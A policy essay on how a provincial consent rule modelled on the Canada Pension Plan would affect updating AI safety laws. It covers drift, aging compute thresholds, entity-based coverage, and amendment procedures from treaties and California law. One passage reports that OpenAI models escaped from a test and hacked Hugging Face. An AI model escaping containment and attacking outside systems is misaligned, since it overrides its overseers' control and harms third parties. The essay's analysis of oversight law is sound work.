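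Most of the pressure on AI law is probably shared among governments, as it was in the EU, where no government voted against the delay. Provinces might still respond differently to the same argument, especially if one had many technology jobs and another had few. A consent rule would work best against a company seeking a favour that mattered to only one or two governments, and worst against a general fear of falling behind.

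Shared pressure can also work against the companies. A bill that took powers away from the provinces would give them all the same reason to refuse, much as state officials from both American parties opposed the federal ban on state AI laws. After a serious AI accident, most provinces might quickly consent to stricter duties, so their tendency to move together could make urgent updates easier as well as rollbacks.

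### Governments that host AI companies

A government with AI companies or data centres in its territory may depend on them for jobs and tax revenue. Cohere, a developer of large language models, was founded in Ontario, the province that would have the strongest veto under the pension rule. Alberta has been trying to attract AI data centres and could block a change together with Quebec. The provinces that once borrowed cheaply from the pension fund had a similar conflict of interest when they voted on benefits.

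The same thresholds would distribute vetoes differently in the United States. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has about 12 per cent of the population and could not block a change alone. The four largest states, California, Texas, Florida and New York, have just over a third of the population and could block one together. So could the 17 smallest states, which have about 7 per cent. Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, would need many other states to join it in blocking a change.

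A government that hosts the AI industry won't necessarily vote the way the industry wants. California has the most to lose if AI companies leave, yet it passed one of the first frontier safety laws. Its officials also answer to many voters who don't work for those companies. A host government has more at stake than others, but it may also know more about the industry, which could make it a better judge of a technical change.

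A law could exclude host governments from voting, but nearly every large province or state hosts some part of the industry, and someone would have to decide how much a government could host before losing its vote. It would be simpler to lower the population test from two thirds to half, so that Ontario could no longer block a change alone. With the invented prices above and Ontario's at $8 million, the cost of stopping an update would rise from $8 million to $13 million, because the company would have to lobby the four Atlantic provinces instead. But the cost of a rollback would fall from $83 million to $71 million, because the company could now leave out Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta together.

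## What happens when AI changes and the rule cannot

Under the pension rule, a company has to win over fewer governments to block an update to a law than to weaken the law. If AI changes fast enough, blocking updates may have the same effect as weakening the law. A testing duty that covers every powerful model this year might cover few of them in five years, even if no one votes to weaken it.

### How a law loses its effect

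The American political scientist Jacob Hacker described this process, which he called drift, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He wanted to explain why Americans faced more financial risk from illness, unemployment and old age than a generation earlier, although conservative politicians had repealed few major social programmes. Part of his answer was that employers had cut back the health insurance and pensions that lawmakers had counted on when they designed those programmes, and Congress had not updated the programmes to fill the gap.

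The US federal minimum wage, for example, rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and does not increase with inflation. By 2025 prices had risen by about half, so the same wage bought about a third less, without Congress voting to cut it.

Hacker thought drift could be deliberate. People who lack the votes to repeal a programme may still have enough to block the amendments that would keep it working. For example, in 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the minimum wage to $15, which restaurant and small-business groups opposed, and the Senate never voted on it. Hacker expected drift to be most common where laws are hard to amend and the officials who run a programme have little freedom to adapt it. A consent rule would make an AI law harder to amend, and precise numbers in the statute would leave officials little freedom to adapt it.

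California has already given up one way to keep its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), up to date. An early version would have let the state's attorney general use regulations to change which developers the law covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year. This was one of several amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Nobody has yet blocked an update to the law, but a company that wants to prevent one now only has to stop the legislature from passing it.

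### Why updates fail under a supermajority rule

Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel modelled drift in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014). In their model, lawmakers choose a policy on a line that might run from loose to strict. Each lawmaker has a preferred point on the line and is less satisfied the further the outcome is from it. Events then shift the outcome while the law's text stays the same. The lawmakers can change the text, but only if a supermajority prefers the new version.

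Suppose ten governments share an AI safety law and seven must consent to any change. This example omits the pension rule's population test, which would not change the point. One government wants a protection level of 1, another wants 2, and so on up to 10. The law's protection starts at level 7 and falls by one level a year as AI improves.

| Year | Level of protection | Governments wanting more | Governments wanting less |
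|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

At the start, six governments want a weaker law, but a change needs seven, so the consent rule prevents a rollback. The rule then blocks every update for three years while protection falls from 7 to 4. In year 3, six governments want a stricter law, but they are also one short.

No update can pass until year 4, and even then it cannot restore the original level. The seventh consent has to come from the government that prefers level 4. It will accept no more than level 5, because anything higher would be further from its preference than the current level 3. If six consents were enough, an update could pass a year earlier, but a rollback could pass on the first day.

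Callander and Krehbiel show that supermajority rules in general create a range of outcomes that nobody can change, and that drift can move a policy far within that range. Drift may leave all lawmakers who dislike unpredictable results worse off, which gives them a reason to let an agency adjust the policy.

In the model, events can push a policy in either direction. An AI law could likewise become stricter by accident. As computing power gets cheaper, a threshold that once covered five large companies might cover fifty ordinary ones, and a consent rule would make it hard to exempt them.

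### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo

Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) describes a different obstacle. In their model, two parties repeatedly choose between two policies, and the current policy stays in force until both agree to replace it. Each party's preference keeps changing with circumstances, and at times both prefer the same policy.

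Each government has to consider whether a policy suits it now and how hard the policy will be to reverse. Suppose that after a serious cyberattack, Alberta and Quebec would both benefit from a rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model. Each values the rule at $2 million for the coming year. Alberta expects that after that year the danger will pass, the rule will cost it $5 million, and Quebec will refuse to repeal it. Alberta therefore rejects the rule, even though it would benefit both governments in the coming year.

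Dziuda and Loeper find that this caution in one party makes the other more cautious. If Quebec expects Alberta to resist reversing decisions, Quebec becomes more reluctant to make them. The parties agree less often than they would if each decision expired before the next one, and in some cases they never agree to any change, even though they often have the same preferences.

The same reasoning applies to loosening. A province might refuse to suspend a pointless reporting duty for a year because it fears never getting the duty back. Such refusals protect the law against some rollbacks that companies present as temporary, but they also keep duties in place that nobody currently wants. Real governments can reduce the problem by trading favours or agreeing on an end date.

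### The thresholds in three laws

AI safety laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because developers can estimate it before training starts and it has roughly tracked what models can do. But these thresholds are fixed, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. As the National Law Review explains, the law covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the threshold, and the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties includes affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two numbers. The bill the legislature first passed also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one.

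The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's test results and number of business users.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably less (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An Anthropic employee later clarified on the forum LessWrong that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

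The table shows how each law would treat a model whose training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other test | Does the model itself fall under the safety duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | No |
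| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate smaller models | Yes, unless the developer shows that it poses no systemic risk |

Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, but a company falls under either state law only if it has also trained, or started to train, at least one model above the compute threshold. Anthropic probably has. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. If they exceeded the threshold, Anthropic must publish a safety framework and report incidents, but only for the models above it. Anthropic voluntarily publishes safety reports on its other models too.

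A rival whose best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would have no duties under the two state laws, however rich the company or capable the model. The EU's lower threshold would still cover that model. So a little over a year after California enacted its law, the state thresholds already fail to cover some models near the frontier, although every leading company may still have at least one model above them.

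Outsiders would have had trouble noticing this. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have put them well within the law's scope, but lowered the estimate after Kaplan's statement. According to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must consider certain criteria when it recommends new definitions, including whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

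### How fast a fixed threshold could age

The best-known recent estimate of efficiency gains comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, and the quality of its algorithms, *b*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

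The number *k* measures how much capability rises with compute. The researchers estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation used the same methods and data. The average estimate of *k* was 0.168. They also found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Each year, developers could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

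The estimate is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations gave central figures of four, five and twenty, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers are suspicious of the highest figure, which comes from LLaMA 3.1. The following table is an extrapolation that assumes one of these rates continues.

| Efficiency gain per year | Total after three years | Total after seven years |
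|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 64 | about 16,000 |
| 6 times | 216 | about 280,000 |
| 20 times | 8,000 | about 1.3 billion |

If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and so could also fall below the EU's threshold. After three years it would take less than 5 × 10²³.

Canadian pension reform has sometimes moved quickly enough to limit the damage. The 2026 contribution cut, which every finance minister supported, will take about nine months from agreement to the first lower deduction, long enough for a fourfold gain in AI. The 1997 reform took just under three years from the actuary's warning, long enough for a gain of about 200-fold. The provinces took five years to ratify the protection for parents' pensions, long enough for a gain of nearly 8,000-fold. Seven years is only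 a little longer than the governments took to go from first supporting a larger plan in 2010 to agreeing on one in 2016, though the consent rule caused little of that delay.

The seven-year figure deserves the least trust because it implies that developers could match one of today's frontier models with fewer than 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and many improvements barely work in such small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ operations but by only 10% in a run of 10²⁰. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies.

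Even if efficiency grew much more slowly, doubling each year, a threshold would be eight times too high after three years for the abilities it originally covered.

If lawmakers want the threshold to cover only the newest and strongest models, growing training budgets may keep those models above it. But if they want to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, more of those models will fall below the threshold with each efficiency gain. California's legislature deferred this problem in SB 53. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation. Under a pension-style rule, amending the law to cover those models would require the consent of several other governments.

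A law could use a more direct measure of capability than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that AI companies pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms would lower the loss, so a limit based on it would capture efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If developers made most of their progress at that stage, a limit based on pretraining loss would become outdated too.

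### Covering companies instead of models

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law stop using models to decide which companies it covers. A frontier AI law would instead apply to a company based on, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or computing. The company's duties would cover its activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly.

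Part of their case is that compute thresholds missed important models almost from the start. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold, which counted training compute and not the computation used to answer questions.

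They also doubt that anyone can define training compute clearly for long. For example:

- Does it include the computation used to generate artificial training data?
- Does a developer count a failed training run that it had to restart?
- If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a smaller model built with that design?

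Lawmakers could answer each question, but they would have to keep revising the answers as methods changed. Under a consent rule, each revision could need the consent of seven provinces, and companies would have good reason to defend any answer that kept their models just below the threshold.

A law that covered companies would deal well with the models Kaplan described. If it applied to any company spending, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, it would cover Anthropic's small models along with its large ones. It would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which California's revenue test would exempt from the heavier duties.

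A dollar threshold also goes out of date, but slowly. With inflation at 2.5 per cent a year, a $500 million threshold would lose about 16 per cent of its real value in seven years, and the law would gradually cover more companies. The Canada Pension Plan still works after almost three decades with a frozen basic exemption. A dollar threshold could be out of date by a similar amount and still cover the leading AI companies.

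The main weakness of covering companies is that it can miss small developers. If training a model costs $100 million today, a 216-fold gain in efficiency over three years would cut the cost to about $460,000, even if computing power got no cheaper. A company that spent so little would escape any law aimed at large developers, which is the same gap a fixed compute threshold leaves.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial answer. They think the law's main task, at least for now, is to help governments learn about the risks, and large companies will usually encounter new dangers first. If a government learned from these companies that a certain ability was dangerous, it would have some time to act before small companies could reproduce that ability. Under a consent rule, though, the government would have to use that time to persuade other governments as well as its own legislature.

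A test based on company size is also easy for lobbyists to target. While California was considering SB 53, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, another concession to the bill's opponents. A consent rule would prevent a similar change after enactment, and the revenue figure would not need frequent updating. A company-size test therefore suits a consent rule better than a compute threshold does, provided lawmakers find another way to deal with small developers.

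### Duties in general terms

Broad wording can also slow drift. A duty to "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm," like the one in the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would still apply when developers invented a new training method. A duty to run three named tests would lose its value as soon as models could pass them without being safe.

But general wording leaves courts or the writers of technical standards to decide what the duty requires. Courts would decide what counts as reasonable care, often only after something had gone wrong. The EU relied on technical standards to explain its general duties for high-risk systems, and when the standards were late, governments postponed the duties. A company that could not get an amendment past the provinces might try to influence the people who write the standards.

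SB 53 mostly lets companies fill in the details. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing the law, describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) therefore favour letting companies design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. A company can then update its framework in weeks, but it can also weaken it that quickly if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A consent rule covering only the statute would not prevent this.

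Even well-drafted general duties leave out powers that nobody thought of or that legislators rejected. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill the governor vetoed, called that a mistake.

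Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later asked California to strengthen it. So a large developer will not always try to block an update, particularly after an embarrassing accident, though it may still oppose the parts that would cost it most.

The state's own proposals go much further than adjusting a threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for

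- safety standards set by the state instead of by companies;
- independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use;
- authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency;
- authority to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

These came less than 14 months after the governor signed SB 53. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on them from January. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think a law could pass early in 2027. If SB 53 had a pension-style consent rule, California would also have to get the consent of several other governments before it could add any of these powers to the act.

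The legislature could instead put the new duties in a separate law and leave SB 53 alone. Hacker calls this layering. Canada's federal government did something similar in the 1970s and 1980s, when it raised the Guaranteed Income Supplement while the provinces were blocking a larger Canada Pension Plan. But the consent rule would not protect the separate law, so a later legislature could repeal it by simple majority. Companies could then lobby away the duties written for the newest dangers more easily than those in SB 53.

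## Ways to keep a protected rule up to date

A pension plan's contribution rate can also go out of date, becoming too low to cover the plan's costs without anyone voting to change it, if people live longer or investments earn less than expected. Section 113.1 of the Canada Pension Plan deals with this through regular reviews and a default provision. An AI law could borrow from that section, from the ozone and shipping treaties, which have other ways of updating technical rules, and from California laws that legislators can strengthen more easily than they can weaken.

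### The pension plan's automatic correction

Canada's pension statute requires the federal and provincial ministers to review the plan's finances every three years. They start with a report from the Chief Actuary, who works at the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal financial regulator. The report gives a minimum contribution rate, roughly the lowest constant rate that would keep the plan's assets in a steady proportion to its spending. The ministers may then recommend changing contributions or benefits.

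If the legislated rate is too low and the ministers have made no recommendation by 1 October of the third year, contributions rise by a formula from the following January. In most cases, pensions also stop rising with inflation for three years. A committee witness quoted on openparliament.ca called this an "autopilot". The next review then examines the plan's finances again, according to the International Social Security Association's summary, *Self-sustaining default provisions* (2010).

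The default does not apply if the ministers recommend a higher rate and the government enacts an increase in time, or if they recommend no increase and the finance minister publishes that recommendation in the government's official gazette. The ministers can therefore decline to repair the plan, but they must do so publicly. Section 113.1 does not specify how many ministers must support a recommendation, which could cause trouble if they disagree.

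The formula sets the employee's rate, and the employer pays the same. It uses three numbers:

- *A* is half the minimum rate for the plan's ordinary costs;
- *C* is half the extra rate that pays for recent improvements in benefits;
- *D* is the employee's current rate minus *C*.

The default applies when *D* is less than *A*, which means current contributions are too low to cover the plan's ordinary costs. The table gives the formula as amended by the Government of Canada's 2026 Act.

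| Situation | New employee rate | Inflation increases in pensions |
|---|---|---|
| *A* is 4.75% or less | *A* + *C* | Continue |
| *A* is above 4.75%, and half of (*A* − *D*) is at most 0.1 percentage points | 4.75% + ½(*A* − 4.75%) + *C* | Stop for three years |
| *A* is above 4.75%, and half of (*A* − *D*) is more than 0.1 percentage points | As above, but with ⅙ in the first year, ⅓ in the second and ½ from the third | Stop for three years |

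If *D* is itself above 4.75 per cent, it replaces 4.75 per cent in the last two rows.

In May 2026, OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026) put the minimum rate for ordinary costs at 9.19 per cent from 2028, plus 0.03 per cent for recent improvements. *A* is therefore 4.595 per cent, *C* is 0.015 per cent and *D* is 4.735 per cent. Since *D* is larger than *A*, the default would not apply.

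Suppose the next regular report, in late 2028, raised the 9.19 per cent to 10.1 per cent because people were living longer, and the ministers made no recommendation by October 2030. *A* would then be 5.05 per cent. Half of (*A* − *D*) would be about 0.16 percentage points, so the increase would take three years:

| Year | Calculation | Employee rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 4.75% + ⅙ × 0.30% + 0.015% | 4.815% |
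| 2032 | 4.75% + ⅓ × 0.30% + 0.015% | 4.865% |
| 2033 onward | 4.75% + ½ × 0.30% + 0.015% | 4.915% |

By 2033 a worker earning $70,000 and their employer would each pay about $110 a year more than at 4.75 per cent. The combined rate of 9.83 per cent would still be below the 10.13 per cent that the plan needed. Pensioners would help close the gap because, with inflation at 2 per cent, their pensions in 2033 would be about 6 per cent lower than if the increases had continued. All three groups would therefore have a reason to press the ministers for a better settlement.

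The default has apparently never raised the rate. The statute set a single rate for 2003 and every later year until the 2026 cut, and CUPE also notes that the base rate had not changed since 2003. That may only be because 9.9 per cent was high enough. Nobody knows whether ministers facing a real shortfall would let pensions freeze or would publish a recommendation to do nothing.

The enhancement that began in 2019 has its own default, which allows for small differences between the minimum and legislated rates. OSFI's *Review of the 32nd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan* gives the enhancement's two minimum rates as 2.01 and 8.04 per cent, slightly above the legislated 2 and 8 per cent. These differences are within the permitted range, so they do not trigger the default. The provinces must consent to the regulations that set this range.

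The Chief Actuary must also report whenever a government bill would materially change the plan's finances. The May 2026 report was one of these and came a month after the government introduced the contribution cut. It found the lower rate sufficient, but projected that the base plan's assets would be 8 per cent smaller in 2050 and 30 per cent smaller in 2100 than without the cut. An AI law could require a similar report on any bill that changed a threshold, so that legislators knew before voting which companies and models would no longer have to comply.

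### Updating without a new agreement

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast procedure, called an adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years, and the member governments can then adjust the limits. The new limits bind every member six months after formal notice, without a new ratification. Governments must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

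The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, known as CFCs, by the late 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, which helped.

Governments cannot use an adjustment to add a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol. They need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 governments agreed to add HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. Under a similar division, lawmakers could quickly lower an AI law's compute threshold, but they would still need the slow procedure to add a duty aimed at a new danger.

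The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, had to abandon a procedure much like the pension rule. Under the 1960 version of its main safety convention, SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member governments accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments from 1966 onward, but none received enough acceptances.

The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government that does nothing accepts the change. Amendments to most of the technical rules now take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. These two tests resemble the pension rule's, except that a government has to act to stop a change. The tonnage test also gives a lot of weight to a few host governments, since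 ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up more than two fifths of world tonnage.

Tacit acceptance helps only after governments have adopted an amendment. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to vote on a plan to charge ships for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported it, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. If companies expected an AI amendment to take effect automatically after adoption, they would likewise concentrate their lobbying on the adoption vote.

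The EU's AI Act already has a fast way to update its compute threshold. Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the figure of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either institution can extend that period by another three months or revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

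The Commission could use the same power to raise the threshold. A company that wanted a higher threshold would need to persuade only the Commission, as long as neither Parliament nor a qualified majority in the Council objected.

The draft treaty on advanced AI from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of its executive council approve new definitions and methods, but an amendment passes only if every member country accepts it. *Article XIV* requires an amendment for any change to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules, and at least a third of the members must support considering it. If the executive council recommends the amendment, a version of tacit acceptance applies, and it passes unless at least one country rejects it within 90 days.

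The boundary between a definition and a purpose is the weak point. If the council raised a limit on training compute a thousandfold, it would change only a number, but the limit might no longer stop anyone. *Article XIV* does not name anyone to decide whether such a change goes too far. The drafters could reduce the risk by capping how far the council may loosen a numerical limit without an amendment.

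| Procedure | What it can change | If a government does nothing | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Pension Plan, section 114 | Benefits and contributions | It withholds consent | Four provinces, or provinces with more than a third of the population |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Limits on chemicals already covered | The change binds it | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries |
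| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Most technical rules | It accepts the change | More than a third of governments, or those with half of world tonnage |
| EU delegated act | The AI Act's compute threshold | It accepts the change | The European Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council |
| Draft AI treaty, fast procedure | Definitions and methods | The change binds it | Half of the executive council |

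### Clauses that work in one direction

These procedures are the same whether a change makes a rule stricter or weaker. A one-way clause, like the one in California's privacy law, makes a law harder to weaken than to strengthen.

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew a proposed ballot measure on privacy after the California legislature agreed to pass a similar law. That law was an ordinary statute, and business groups spent much of the next year lobbying for exemptions. Mactaggart then proposed a new measure, Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020 with 56 per cent of the vote.

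California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by voters unless the voters approve the change or the law permits it. Proposition 24, a consumer privacy law passed by voters, permits amendments by simple majority if they are consistent with and further its purpose, and its stated aims rule out amendments that weaken consumer privacy. In 2024 legislators used this power to add data from a person's brain or nerves to the list of sensitive information. Updates like this need only the majority required for an ordinary law, but weakening the privacy protections requires voter approval.

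*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) is a draft ballot measure that would create a seven-member state commission to certify frontier AI companies' safety plans. The legislature could amend the act to further its purposes, but only by a two-thirds vote of each house. Any amendment that narrowed coverage, weakened enforcement, reduced the commission's authority or limited companies' duty to reduce harm would also need voters' approval. Slightly more than a third of either house could therefore block an improvement, which makes the clause less useful for updates than the one in Proposition 24.

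The commission would instead make most updates. It would have to revise the definition of a frontier system at least once a year, and within 90 days if it was missing dangerous systems. In an emergency, it could make a change that took effect immediately but expired after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal procedure.

The draft contained a provision that was already out of date. Until the commission set its own criteria, a company would have to notify the state of various advances, including a 20 per cent improvement on any of four named tests. Leading models already scored above 90 per cent on some of these tests, so they could not improve on them by 20 per cent. The draft had other triggers, and the commission could name new tests, but legislators could not have replaced this trigger without a two-thirds vote.

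In 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, prepared rival ballot measures on children's use of AI, which they later merged. The combined measure would require age checks and yearly safety audits, according to AI CERTs' *OpenAI’s Youth Act Reframes AI Safety Regulation in California*. Steve Padilla, a state senator, objected that it would put the rules beyond the legislature's reach. That worry is reasonable for any entrenched law that a regulated company helps write, though a one-way clause would at least let legislators make the law stricter.

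The children's measure needed 546,651 valid signatures by late June 2026 to qualify for the November ballot. It is unclear whether that measure or Oldham's proposal qualified, so Oldham's amendment clause is better treated as a draft than as a rule that has been tested in practice.

### When people disagree about what is weaker

Some changes clearly weaken a law, such as abolishing incident reports, and others clearly strengthen it, such as shortening the deadline for those reports. A one-way clause also has to cover changes that partly weaken the law and partly strengthen it.

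Suppose a law covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and legislators want to replace that test with one covering companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. One company spends $3 billion and has many efficient models, all below the compute threshold. Another spends $600 million, most of it on a single model just above the threshold. The amendment would bring the first company under the law and release the second.

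Supporters could fairly call this an update, since the larger company probably has more dangerous models. But under a clause like Oldham's, exempting the smaller company might count as narrowing coverage and require the voters' approval. Legislators could avoid the dispute by adding the new test and keeping the old one. If they did this repeatedly, companies would have to comply with a growing number of outdated tests.

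The second case concerns a duty that protects people but also exposes them to harm. Suppose a law bars a developer from releasing a model that can find serious software flaws until outside testers have approved it. An amendment would let the developer give the model immediately to maintainers of important software, so they could fix the flaws before criminals found them.

The amendment would clearly weaken the developer's duty. More people would have a dangerous tool sooner, and one of them might misuse it or let it leak. But software would be safer by the time a rival released a similar model. Whether the public would be less safe overall depends on how quickly the software's maintainers could fix its flaws and how soon a rival model would appear. A clause that listed forbidden changes would probably block the amendment, while one that allowed changes that furthered the law's purpose might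 permit it.

California courts have settled such questions, though not quickly. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, regulated insurance rates and let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes. In 1990 the legislature exempted surety insurers, which guarantee that someone else will meet an obligation, from having to get their rates approved. The state's Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995, in *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson*. The court presumed that the legislature had acted validly, but did not treat as final the legislature's statement that the exemption furthered the measure's purposes.

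Five years would be a very long wait in AI, and a judge would have to predict how an amendment would affect a technology that specialists disagree about. The governments that share the law could decide sooner. An amendment presented as an improvement might take effect after 60 days unless a blocking group of governments objected that it was a rollback, in which case it would need full consent. But a company could then defeat any update by persuading a blocking group to call it a rollback. To limit this, the law could accept an objection only if an independent technical body agreed that the amendment might increase risk.

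### Assembling an AI version

A Canadian AI law could combine these procedures by using a consent rule for the parts that change slowly and a faster method for the rest. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

| Part | What it would contain | How governments could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Core duties | Write and follow a safety framework, test models, secure their weights and report incidents | Ordinary Act of Parliament to strengthen them; provincial consent as well to weaken them |
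| Technical layer | Compute and spending thresholds, the definition of training compute and the required tests | Decision of the technical body; a blocking group has 60 days to stop any loosening |
| Technical body | Specialists appointed by several governments | Provincial consent to change its powers, funding or appointments |
| Review | Every year, and within 90 days of a serious incident | Provincial consent to make reviews less frequent |
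| Default | The compute threshold falls fourfold each year | Provincial consent to stop or slow it |

Whether Parliament could be bound by such an arrangement is a separate legal question. Even if it could, each part of the arrangement might fail for reasons specific to that part.

#### Core duties and the technical layer

Broad core duties would need few amendments, but their effect would depend on the rules set by the technical body. If that body replaced a hard test with an easy one, every company could pass even though the protected duty in the statute had not changed.

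The 60-day objection period is meant to catch changes that loosen a rule. It borrows from tacit acceptance in maritime treaties but applies only to loosening, so the body could tighten a rule without waiting. A small province might still miss the significance of a revised test among dozens of routine changes. The body could reduce that risk by publishing, with every proposal, a list of the companies and models that the change would release from the rule.

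The arrangement could also produce rules that are too strict. If the body lowered a threshold by mistake and brought hundreds of harmless companies under the rule, four provinces could block the correction. One remedy, suggested by Oldham's 180-day limit on emergency changes, is to let an urgent tightening expire unless the body confirms it after hearing from the companies.

#### The technical body

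The technical commission would become the easiest target for lobbying. Under Oldham's proposal, legislators would need voters' approval to narrow the law's coverage, but the commission could narrow it by regulation by raising the threshold for a frontier system. A company that won over four of the seven commissioners might get the narrower coverage it could not get from the legislature.

Oldham tries to prevent this with strict rules on who can serve. The proposal excludes current employees of frontier companies, anyone with more than $250,000 invested in one of them, and anyone who held a senior job there in the previous three years. Former commissioners could not work for such a company for five years. These rules would prevent many obvious conflicts of interest, but they would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because the companies employ them. The commission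 would still depend on the companies for information about their models and for its budget, which would come from fees they pay.

Pressure can come from governments too. In 1998 Canada's Chief Actuary, Bernard Dussault, lost his job while preparing a report on the pension plan. He alleged that his superiors had pressed for changes that would make the plan's finances look better, which they denied. Since 1999 the Chief Actuary's office has asked outside experts to review its reports, and three independent actuaries did the latest review, according to OSFI's *Independent review supports 32nd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan*. They found the methods and assumptions reasonable. The British government's actuarial department also gives an opinion, which OSFI publishes with the panel's report.

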